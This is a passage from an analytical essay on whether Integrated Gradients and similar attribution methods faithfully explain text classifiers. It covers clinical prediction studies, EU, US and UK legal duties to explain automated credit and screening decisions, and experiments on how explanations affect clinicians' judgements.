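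*BiPETE*, by Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025), predicts alcohol and substance use disorders in people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Its tokens are codes for diagnoses, drugs and abnormal laboratory results rather than words. Lee and colleagues justify using IG by its axioms, including completeness, and then use medical research to explain the results. But completeness holds for any model, so it is not evidence that the attribution scores reflect anything medical.

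The medical explanations are no better as a test, because they can fit whether a code is read as raising or lowering risk. Lee and colleagues divided each code's average score among patients the model correctly identified as future cases by its average among those it correctly cleared. They read a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk and one below 1 as a sign of lower risk. The last column below is based on the numbers of cases and controls they report for each code. In the whole depression group, 21% were cases.

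| Code | Described as | Ratio | Share who were cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal prothrombin time (blood clotting) | Higher risk | 11.2 | 31% |
| Peripheral vascular disease | Higher risk | 40.6 | 19% |
| Vancomycin (an antibiotic) | Higher risk | 5.2 | 21% |
| Flatulence and related conditions | Higher risk | 0.06 | 19% |
| Naloxone (reverses opioid overdoses) | Lower risk | 0.01 | 21% |
| Intracranial injury | Lower risk | 0.003 | 24% |
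| Abnormal platelet count | Lower risk | 0.92 | 32% |

Lee and colleagues explain that chronic conditions such as vascular disease raise the risk through stress and pain, while head injuries and movement disorders lower it because patients see doctors regularly. Either explanation would fit either group of conditions. The ratio for flatulence may be a misprint, since it indicates lower risk under their own rule, but they still describe how flatulence could lead to substance misuse. They say naloxone appears protective because it saves lives, although a record of an overdose drug could equally be a warning sign.

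The shares of cases show that a code's score may have little to do with how common the disorder is among patients who have that code. This does not prove that the scores are wrong, since a model can use a code in combination with others. The ratio is also flawed. If a code's average scores were −0.4 among future cases and −0.1 among the others, the ratio would be 4, and the code would count as a sign of higher risk even though it lowered the output for the people who became ill.

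The most recent of the four papers is *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), in which Du, Adamek and colleagues apply IG to a model trained on coded records from a database of 75 million patients. They report that the highlighted codes often match known risk factors for worsening asthma. They are more candid about the limits of their evidence, stating that this check is qualitative and leaving formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work.

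Computing time is a weak reason for leaving such tests out when the model is small. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained their three models with five seeds each and ran every analysis, including the deletion and insertion tests, in about two and a half hours on a laptop.

### What sensible and strange highlights prove

Highlights that make clinical sense are weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful, because an unfaithful method can produce them too. Texts about suicide or depression are full of distressing words, so even a method that picked content words at random would often highlight some. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of faithful methods and 60% of unfaithful ones would highlight sensible words for some condition. Someone who thought a method equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful should, after seeing sensible highlights, raise their estimate that it is faithful only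 from 50% to 57%.

Sensible highlights can also discourage people from looking for errors. Du and colleagues found that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another lung condition, was among the strongest predictors of worsening asthma, and cited the known overlap between the two diseases. But their study excluded patients with a record of that disease before the prediction date, so its code should hardly have appeared in the model's input. Perhaps the exclusion missed some patients or applied only to certain kinds of record. If a code unrelated to asthma had ranked as highly, someone would probably have checked the data.

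Even a faithful score for a sensible feature may have an unexpected cause. Du and colleagues point out that doctors order some blood tests mainly for hospital inpatients. A high score for such a test may reflect where the patient was treated and how ill the doctor thought she was, rather than anything in her blood.

Strange highlights are also ambiguous, because they can come from a fault in the explanation or a possible shortcut in the model. In the dementia study, "okay" had the largest average score in magnitude, at −0.52, about twice the size of the next largest. It appeared once in each of 12 test transcripts. IG may have scored the word wrongly, or the model may have relied on it, perhaps because healthy speakers in the training data tended to finish with "okay" or because one interviewer's habits led them to say it. The score looks the same in both cases.

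A third possibility comes from the medical coding study, in which Edin and colleagues found that attention and AttInGrad often gave high scores to brackets, asterisks and line breaks. They suggest that the model may store information about the surrounding text at these positions and use it when making its prediction. If so, a highlighted bracket would correctly show where the model kept the information, rather than being a mistake or a shortcut, but a coder could not tell from it which words the information came from.

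Removing such oddities from a screening product's display, as developers are often tempted to do, would make the highlights more convincing without making them more faithful, and could hide an artefact that a developer needed to see. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these symbols to zero, attention's agreement with the marked evidence rose from 36.5% to 40.2%. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde likewise left out punctuation and stray word fragments before they listed the top words, which is reasonable in a summary for researchers.

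Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde could investigate "okay" by deleting it from the 12 transcripts and rerunning the model. If the dementia probability rose, the model responded to the word, and they could then find out who says "okay" in the recordings and why. If nothing changed, the attribution score might be wrong or the word might be redundant. Adding "okay" to transcripts that lack it would help to show which explanation is right.

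## What the law asks of an explanation

A developer can keep testing a word like "okay" until she knows why the model responds to it, but a person the model has screened out usually gets only one explanation. Laws differ on what standard that explanation must meet, who must give it, and who can ask for it. We can compare these laws by applying them to one hypothetical refusal.

Suppose a warehouse worker asks a lender for €8,000 to buy a car. Her statement reads: "I started at the warehouse three months ago. My rent went up in May. I want a car so that I can visit my parents." The broker that forwards it adds "Sent via Broker 7" at the foot. A vendor's classifier gives the statement a 0.80 probability of default, and the lender refuses everyone at 0.60 or above. With the refusal, she receives these Integrated Gradients (IG) scores, which the software has scaled so that the highest is 1:

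| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| months | 1.00 |
| three | 0.85 |
| rent | 0.50 |
| May | 0.30 |
| parents | −0.20 |

The software treats the broker's line as boilerplate and leaves it out of the list. Deleting that line would lower the probability to 0.35 and get her the loan, while deleting the sentence about her job would lower it only to 0.78.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions made by a machine alone that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful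 information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since answered much of the question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the European right "now has content".

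The earlier judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned who owes the explanation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that refused a loan, and the Court had to decide whether the agency itself had made a decision. It ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

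In the invented case, the lender draws strongly on the vendor's score because it applies a fixed threshold to it. If the vendor runs the scoring as its own service, as SCHUFA did, the vendor owes the applicant an explanation. If the vendor only supplies software that the lender runs for its own purposes, the lender owes the explanation. The same duty would probably apply if an employee looked at the coloured words before each refusal but nearly always followed the score.

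The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

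The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used. The company had to explain the processing even if it was complex. A mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the actual profiling had given a different result from the one she received, the company had to explain the difference.

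The Court also said the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, one that told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court did not require this form of explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A vendor therefore cannot refuse to explain its model just by calling it secret, but the applicant may never see the evidence she would need to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could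 check for consistency. The CJEU did not make this the minimum that a company must disclose.

The warehouse worker's list would fail this standard. It leaves out the line that decided her case, so it does not describe what the vendor applied. Adding the line would not be enough, because a column of decimals, much like a bare formula, would be hard for her to understand without knowing what a score of 1.00 measures and which baseline the software used. A better explanation would be: "Your application came through Broker 7. Without that line, the same statement would have scored 0.35, and we lend below 0.60." The lender could write this after running the model one more time, and would not need an attribution method.

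Some earlier national judgments required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that appeal judges in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the general weights of the factors, which describe how a system treats everyone. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the CJEU, had also wanted reasons for the individual result. General weights alone now look inadequate because the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

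### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's AI Act separates a provider's duties to the organisations that use its system (deployers) from the deployers' duties to the people they screen. Articles 13 and 14 cover the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to override it and to stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much.

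A provider could offer an IG display as one of the tools for interpreting the output, but Articles 13 and 14 would not entitle the applicant to see it. An unfaithful display would also undermine the oversight that Article 14 is meant to ensure. A loan officer who sees "three months" in red has a sensible reason to agree with the model, but she might have overruled it if the display had highlighted the broker's line instead.

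Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision the right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so an employer cannot avoid the duty by having a personnel officer make the final choice. A list of words could cover some of the "main elements" but not the system's role, such as where the threshold was or whether anyone reviewed the result. The article applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which leaves out most medical devices.

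In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for the uses in Annex III. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. These include Article 86, which the regulation did not postpone.

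Article 86 is probably of little practical use yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Under Article 111 of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a classifier in 2026 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to give an applicant an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

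Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski argues that credit scoring is therefore governed by the Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for a review and for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the consumer does not have to show how strongly the lender relied on the score.

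The directive also limits creditworthiness assessments to income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances that are necessary and proportionate. A broker's number would be hard to defend under that test. The list of scored words would therefore hide the feature most likely to make the assessment unlawful and show one that the lender is allowed to use instead.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

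If the same person applied in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require the lender to give her a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons, and the lender cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

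Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with her credit. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". By the same logic, the lender would have to disclose the broker's line, but would not have to say how or why the line counted against her.

The words "months", "three" and "rent" are not specific reasons, so someone would have to translate them into one. A lender would probably choose "length of employment", which is on the checklist in the regulation's sample form. That translation could introduce another error, because "three months" might equally refer to unpaid rent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders can rely on the checklist only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the principal ones.

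The commentary describes how lenders can select reasons from an ordinary scorecard, which adds up the points an applicant earns for each factor. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum passing score, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for length of employment and 40 for income, while people who barely passed averaged 35 and 45. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so the lender reports length of employment.

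For a scorecard like this, IG can give exactly the same answer. If the total score is s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + …, then the IG score for factor i is:

IG_i = s_i(x_i) − s_i(x′_i)

If the lender uses each person who barely passed as a baseline and averages the results, her IG attributions are −25 for time in her job and −5 for income. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes, so there is a good argument that this version of IG would be lawful for a scorecard.

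The argument does not extend easily to a text classifier. Words do not each have a fixed number of points, because the effect of one depends on the others, so it is unclear which results would count as "substantially similar". Attribution methods also usually compare an application with a blank text rather than with a successful application. A word such as "loan" might then score highly even if every applicant used it, in which case it could not explain why this applicant failed when others passed.

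In one respect, IG suits the American rule better than a deletion test does. If an applicant has a recent bankruptcy and an unpaid court judgment, and either is enough for a refusal, deleting one at a time would reveal no reason, because the other would still lead to a refusal, as with the two warning words. IG could divide the score between them, and a notice naming both would be accurate.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. IG and SHAP explain a model after it is finished. The CFPB said in an endnote that such explanations are approximations, whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, "which may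 not be possible with less interpretable models".

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it would issue guidance only when that guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It also said many of its documents had gone beyond the law, but it did not identify an error in either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

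The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the bureau's 2023 circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. The withdrawal removed an explicit warning about attribution methods, but lenders must still give accurate principal reasons. That requirement, which was central to the 2022 circular, comes from Regulation B and its commentary, which the withdrawal left in place.

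### State laws and the United Kingdom

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new statute, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the change as a shift from risk assessments and a duty of care to notices, including disclosures after an adverse outcome. The organisation that uses the system must give the consumer a plain-language explanation within 30 days, according to Particle News.

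A consumer in Colorado will also be able to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision, and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors.

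A vendor might offer its attribution list as the "principal factors". In the warehouse worker's case, the list would lead the reviewer to check the wrong evidence. She would confirm from a payslip that the job was three months old and probably uphold the refusal without asking about the broker.

In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions. Those businesses must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's because they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person can ask what the business used the technology for, how the output affected the decision, and how the technology processed her personal information to produce that output. A list of words without an explanation of the threshold would answer only part of this request. Businesses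 may withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act, so these rules matter more to a job applicant than to someone refused a loan.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to make solely automated decisions, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about significant solely automated decisions, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply if an employee merely approved the score. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic, but British courts are not bound by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it is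 unclear whether they will require an account of what the company "actually applied".

### Three ways the list can fail

The invented list misdescribes the model, but even an accurate list can be inadequate. Suppose the vendor fixes its software and retrains the model without brokers' lines, and the sentence about the new job is now the main reason for the refusal. The same scores might then be faithful, but the applicant still might not understand them. Even if she did, they would not show whether six months in the job would have been enough, because IG scores do not establish how changing the text would affect the decision.

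The table gives one interpretation of how each duty applies to these failures. Only the first row rests on a CJEU judgment, and the clearest answers in the other rows come from the wording of the rules.

| Duty | False of the model | True but unintelligible | True but silent on what would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fails | Fails | May pass |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably fails | Fails | Probably passes |
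| Consumer Credit Directive | Probably fails | Fails | Unclear, since the explanation must cover effects on the decision |
| Regulation B | Fails | Fails until the lender turns it into specific reasons | Passes |
| Colorado | Probably fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| California | Probably fails | Fails | Probably passes |

No law in the table clearly requires a counterfactual, though this is often what a refused applicant most wants. American lenders need not say which way a factor would have to change. In Europe, a company has some incentive to offer a counterfactual, because the CJEU has said that a court may accept one.

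Unintelligible lists are the easiest of the three to recognise. Górski cites studies in which lawyers saw passages with fragments marked as most relevant to a model's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. If lawyers struggle with highlighted text, a loan applicant is unlikely to do better without help.

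A lender can fix this by writing a sentence such as "You have not been in your job long enough." But if the underlying list is false, the clearer sentence is worse, because the applicant would probably believe it and plan around it, whereas she could dismiss "months: 1.00" as gibberish. She might wait a year, apply again through Broker 7 and be refused again. A lender that checks only whether customers understand its explanations would not discover that the explanation was false.

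False lists are also the hardest for an applicant to detect, since she sees neither the model nor other people's results. CK had an unusual clue, because the good score Dun & Bradstreet sent her obviously contradicted the refusal, but a plausible list of words gives no such clue.

### Whether a legal reason has to be faithful

Lawyers disagree about how much the inner workings of a model should matter to these duties. Górski argues that explanations of a model's computation are the wrong thing to give consumers. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how she justifies it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not to report her mood or the firing of her neurons. He thinks a bank should justify a credit decision in the same way, in terms that the customer can act on and a supervisor can examine. On this view, even perfectly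 faithful IG scores would not be enough.

Courts have sometimes accepted an unexplained score when a person gave separate reasons for the decision. Górski cites the 2016 Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, in which the courts used this reasoning to allow a secret formula for predicting reoffending.

The opposing view is that an unfaithful reason is a false statement about why the lender refused. The CFPB took this position in its 2022 circular, and the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" supports it. The purposes of the American rule also support it, since the circular describes them as discouraging discrimination and letting applicants correct mistakes. If most of Broker 7's customers belonged to one ethnic group, a notice about length of employment would conceal possible discrimination. It would also leave the applicant trying to correct the wrong thing.

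The reasons for a refusal depend largely on whether a person made a separate decision. If a loan officer reads the statement, considers the new job and the higher rent, and refuses because of them, those are the reasons, whatever the model computed. But the lender in the example refuses everyone at 0.60 or above without any such review, so a justification based on the applicant's job would describe reasoning that never took place.

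Górski's argument does not make such a justification acceptable, since he criticises technical explanations for sometimes failing to match what the system did. His disagreement with the other side is over what a lender must add to an accurate reason, and on that he has a good case. A customer needs to know why a factor is relevant and what she can do about it, and an attribution provides neither.

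Both the CJEU and the American commentary require accuracy about the factors in a decision, but not an account of the computation. A lender therefore needs evidence that the factors it names affected the result and that it has not left out a more important one. It does not need a correct score for every token. IG scores could help a lender choose which factors to investigate, but they cannot provide that evidence by themselves, because they would add up correctly for any model.

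No court or regulator appears to have decided whether IG, SHAP or a similar method meets any of these duties for a neural network. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was a statement about equal weighting, not a set of attributions. The CFPB's endnote required validation but named no method or test, and the bureau has withdrawn it.

The first such case might not need a ruling on the mathematics. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs from the company, including material the company considers secret. It could ask the vendor to run the warehouse worker's statement again without the broker's line. A result of 0.35 would show that the list left out the main reason for the refusal.

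## What clinicians and medical regulators need

A clinician reads an explanation while she is still deciding what to do, unlike a refused applicant, who reads it after the decision. Suppose a psychologist interviews a 17-year-old boy and thinks he seems well, but a classifier run on the transcript puts him at high risk of psychosis. She can arrange a full assessment, which will take hours and may frighten his family, or she can trust her impression and send him home. An explanation is useful to her if it makes her more likely to follow the model when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong.

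### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The researchers asked them to imagine situations such as an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven the prediction, so that they could compare those facts with their own judgement. Developers offer attributions for this purpose.

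The clinicians also asked how certain the model was, where it tended to fail and what information it lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. They expected an explanation to affect what they did next. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, is no help if doctors would do the same thing at any age.

Tonekaboni and colleagues added that explanations should be consistent, meaning they should change when the prediction changes but not when only the model's design changes. The second requirement can conflict with faithfulness, because two models may reach the same output by relying on different words.

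Ten people at one hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning, do not represent all clinicians. But mental health staff made a similar request in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), a case study of a tool built from patients' records. One person at a project meeting asked for "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". Staff told the developers that good performance was not enough, because they had to know why a patient's risk was high so that they could trust the alarm, account for their decisions and plan treatment.

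The "reason" for a screening decision could mean what influenced the model's output or what is wrong with the patient. A faithful attribution would show the clinician part of what influenced the output, but she needs to know what is wrong with the patient to plan treatment.

In Fong, Wang and colleagues' *CHiRPE* (2026), 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants compared ways of explaining a classifier much like the one in the psychologist's clinic. The researchers had trained it on 943 transcripts of interviews about early symptoms of psychosis. All the explanations started from SHAP scores, and these are the average ratings for how interpretable they were:

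| Explanation | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| The sentence with the highest score | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one written summary | 4.32 |

The experts clearly disliked coloured words. However, they rated how well they thought they could interpret each format, not whether it was faithful or improved their decisions, and the written summaries are less directly connected to the classifier than the colours are. One language model rewrote each part of the interview in the third person, and the classifier read only that version. A second language model then wrote the explanation and added a quotation from the interview. The psychologist would therefore see the boy's own words as part of the explanation, although the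 classifier had never read them in that form. The classifier also labelled each part separately and took a majority vote, so a vivid passage about guilt might explain only one vote among many.

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) found a similar preference for prose among 32 clinicians, about four-fifths of them nurses. Their model used admission notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. Fifteen clinicians preferred reasons written by GPT-4, and 12 preferred words highlighted by LIME. None ranked highlights based on attention weights first, and 21 complained that these highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome.

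GPT-4 had seen the note and the predicted outcome but not how the classifier worked, so its reasons were a second opinion on the patient. A nurse may well find that more useful than an explanation of the model, but she should know which one she is reading. The complaints about "of" and "with" also concern plausibility and do not show that the highlights were unfaithful. Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant content, so participants did not see the worst explanations.

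Clinicians in the focus groups for *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020) said that SHAP displays helped them judge whether a prediction was credible. They compared the highlighted risk factors with their medical knowledge. This is sensible, but it works only if the display is faithful and clinicians recognise bad reasons. Experiments can test the second condition.

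### What explanations do to decisions

An explanation can improve clinicians' average accuracy without helping them to spot a single error. Suppose a model is right in 70% of yes/no cases, and a clinician agrees with it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She is correct when she accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one:

accuracy = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Now suppose a persuasive display makes her agree 80% of the time, again whether the model is right or wrong:

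accuracy = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The clinician's accuracy has risen by eight points, but she now rejects only a fifth of the model's wrong outputs instead of two-fifths. Researchers therefore have to report separately how clinicians perform when the model is wrong.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with a heat map over the chest X-ray.

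The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help them recover from the drop, even when the maps exposed the model's shortcut by highlighting something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Even a faithful explanation may therefore fail to protect patients if clinicians do not use it to reject the output.

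These results concern images and may not carry over to text. A patch of colour over a bone does not show whether the model responded to the bone's density, its shape or something behind it. In text, a highlighted reference such as "Ref. B" is easier to recognise as a bad reason. But if a dementia classifier highlights "okay", the clinician may still have no idea why the word matters.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map made with SmoothGrad, a gradient method. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last, so the gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

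Written explanations may be riskier than heat maps. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's answer came with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Across all cases, average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants were about 6 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with only the heat map, and about 7 points less accurate than with both.

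Participants nevertheless ranked written explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI was less accurate when it showed heat maps than when it gave written explanations, although the same classifier made the predictions in both cases. Developers who choose a format by asking clinicians what they like could pick one that makes errors harder to catch. The most popular format in Fong and colleagues' study combined text with a chart. This may be safer than text alone, but they did not test how it affected decisions when the classifier was wrong.

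Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how clinically accurate each explanation was. When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was fairly accurate about the X-ray, participants were about 10 points more likely to accept the wrong finding than with no explanation. Highlighted text may carry the same risk, because the highlighted words always come from the text itself. If a model wrongly rates a crisis chat as severe and highlights "pills", the counsellor can confirm that the young person did write "pills" and may feel reassured about the rating.

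Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran an experiment without images, and closer to mental health screening. They asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had scored each drug as 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation. Their averages with recommendations, which the researchers had written to look like a model's output, were:

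| Explanation shown | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that it used diagnostic codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four relevant facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The list of relevant facts is the nearest equivalent to an attribution. When the recommendation was wrong, the list was the only format with which clinicians did significantly worse than with no recommendation. The list itself may not have been the cause, because wrong recommendations without an explanation gave 0.298, and the confidence intervals for the two results overlap heavily. But the list did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, and they were as confident in their choices with it as with no recommendation.

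The closest evidence on gradient highlights for text comes from contracts. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people judged whether statements agreed with a confidentiality agreement, and some saw highlights made with gradient times input. About half the written comments on how explanations affected decisions described using them to find relevant passages. One participant called the highlights a waste of time. Another noticed that no highlighted passage discussed technical information, and became more confident that the agreement did not cover it.

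That inference is unsafe, because the highlights show which words scored highly for one output and may leave out other relevant passages. A counsellor who reads only the coloured parts of a two-hour chat could miss the most worrying sentence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether clinicians reading text coloured by Integrated Gradients (IG) can catch a model's errors. The image studies give reason to doubt that the colours would help, but they are not conclusive.

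### Whether validation should carry the weight

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that clinicians should not rely on these methods for decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows where a model detected something important but not what it detected, and clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. The explanation is also an approximation and may be wrong for an individual patient. Doctors already prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully understands how. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted trust in AI to rest on similar evidence, from thorough validation in the populations where clinicians will use it.

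The argument also applies to text. If the word "alone" is highlighted in red in a chat, the model may have detected loneliness, or it may have responded to a phrase common in one counsellor's closing questions. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* likewise holds that current post-hoc methods in psychiatry cannot give the reasons behind a prediction about an individual patient.

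Defenders reply that explanations help find errors. Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, applied IG to models that read doctors' requests for head scans and chose one of ten scanning protocols. Removing the highest-scoring words lowered BERT's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.62, while removing the lowest-scoring words lowered it only to 0.86. Removing random words would have been a better comparison. They then examined the important words in requests that the model had misclassified, and found signs of systematic errors to correct before anyone used the model in a clinic.

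This is a good use of attributions, but it is consistent with the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who saw a role for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing a model. Talebi and colleagues knew the right protocol for every request and could look for patterns across many mistakes, while a clinician with one new patient has neither advantage.

Validation can also miss errors that explanations reveal. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, some models for detecting a collapsed lung rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model would do well on test images from the same hospitals, because they contain drains too, but fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing on untreated patients would expose the fault, but someone has to think of that test, and a heat map that highlights the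 drain might give them the idea. However, heat maps have been poor at revealing shortcuts that nobody already suspected.

There is also a strong argument for giving reasons to people who want to contest a decision. A patient refused a referral can do little with the fact that the model is right 90% of the time, but she can dispute a specific reason. This doesn't justify giving her an unfaithful attribution, because it would lead her to dispute the wrong thing.

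A hospital buying a tool this year has to judge it on the methods that exist. Defenders can also say that the methods will improve, and the paper's title limits its criticism to "current approaches", but refinement cannot remove the limits that the impossibility theorem places on every complete and linear method.

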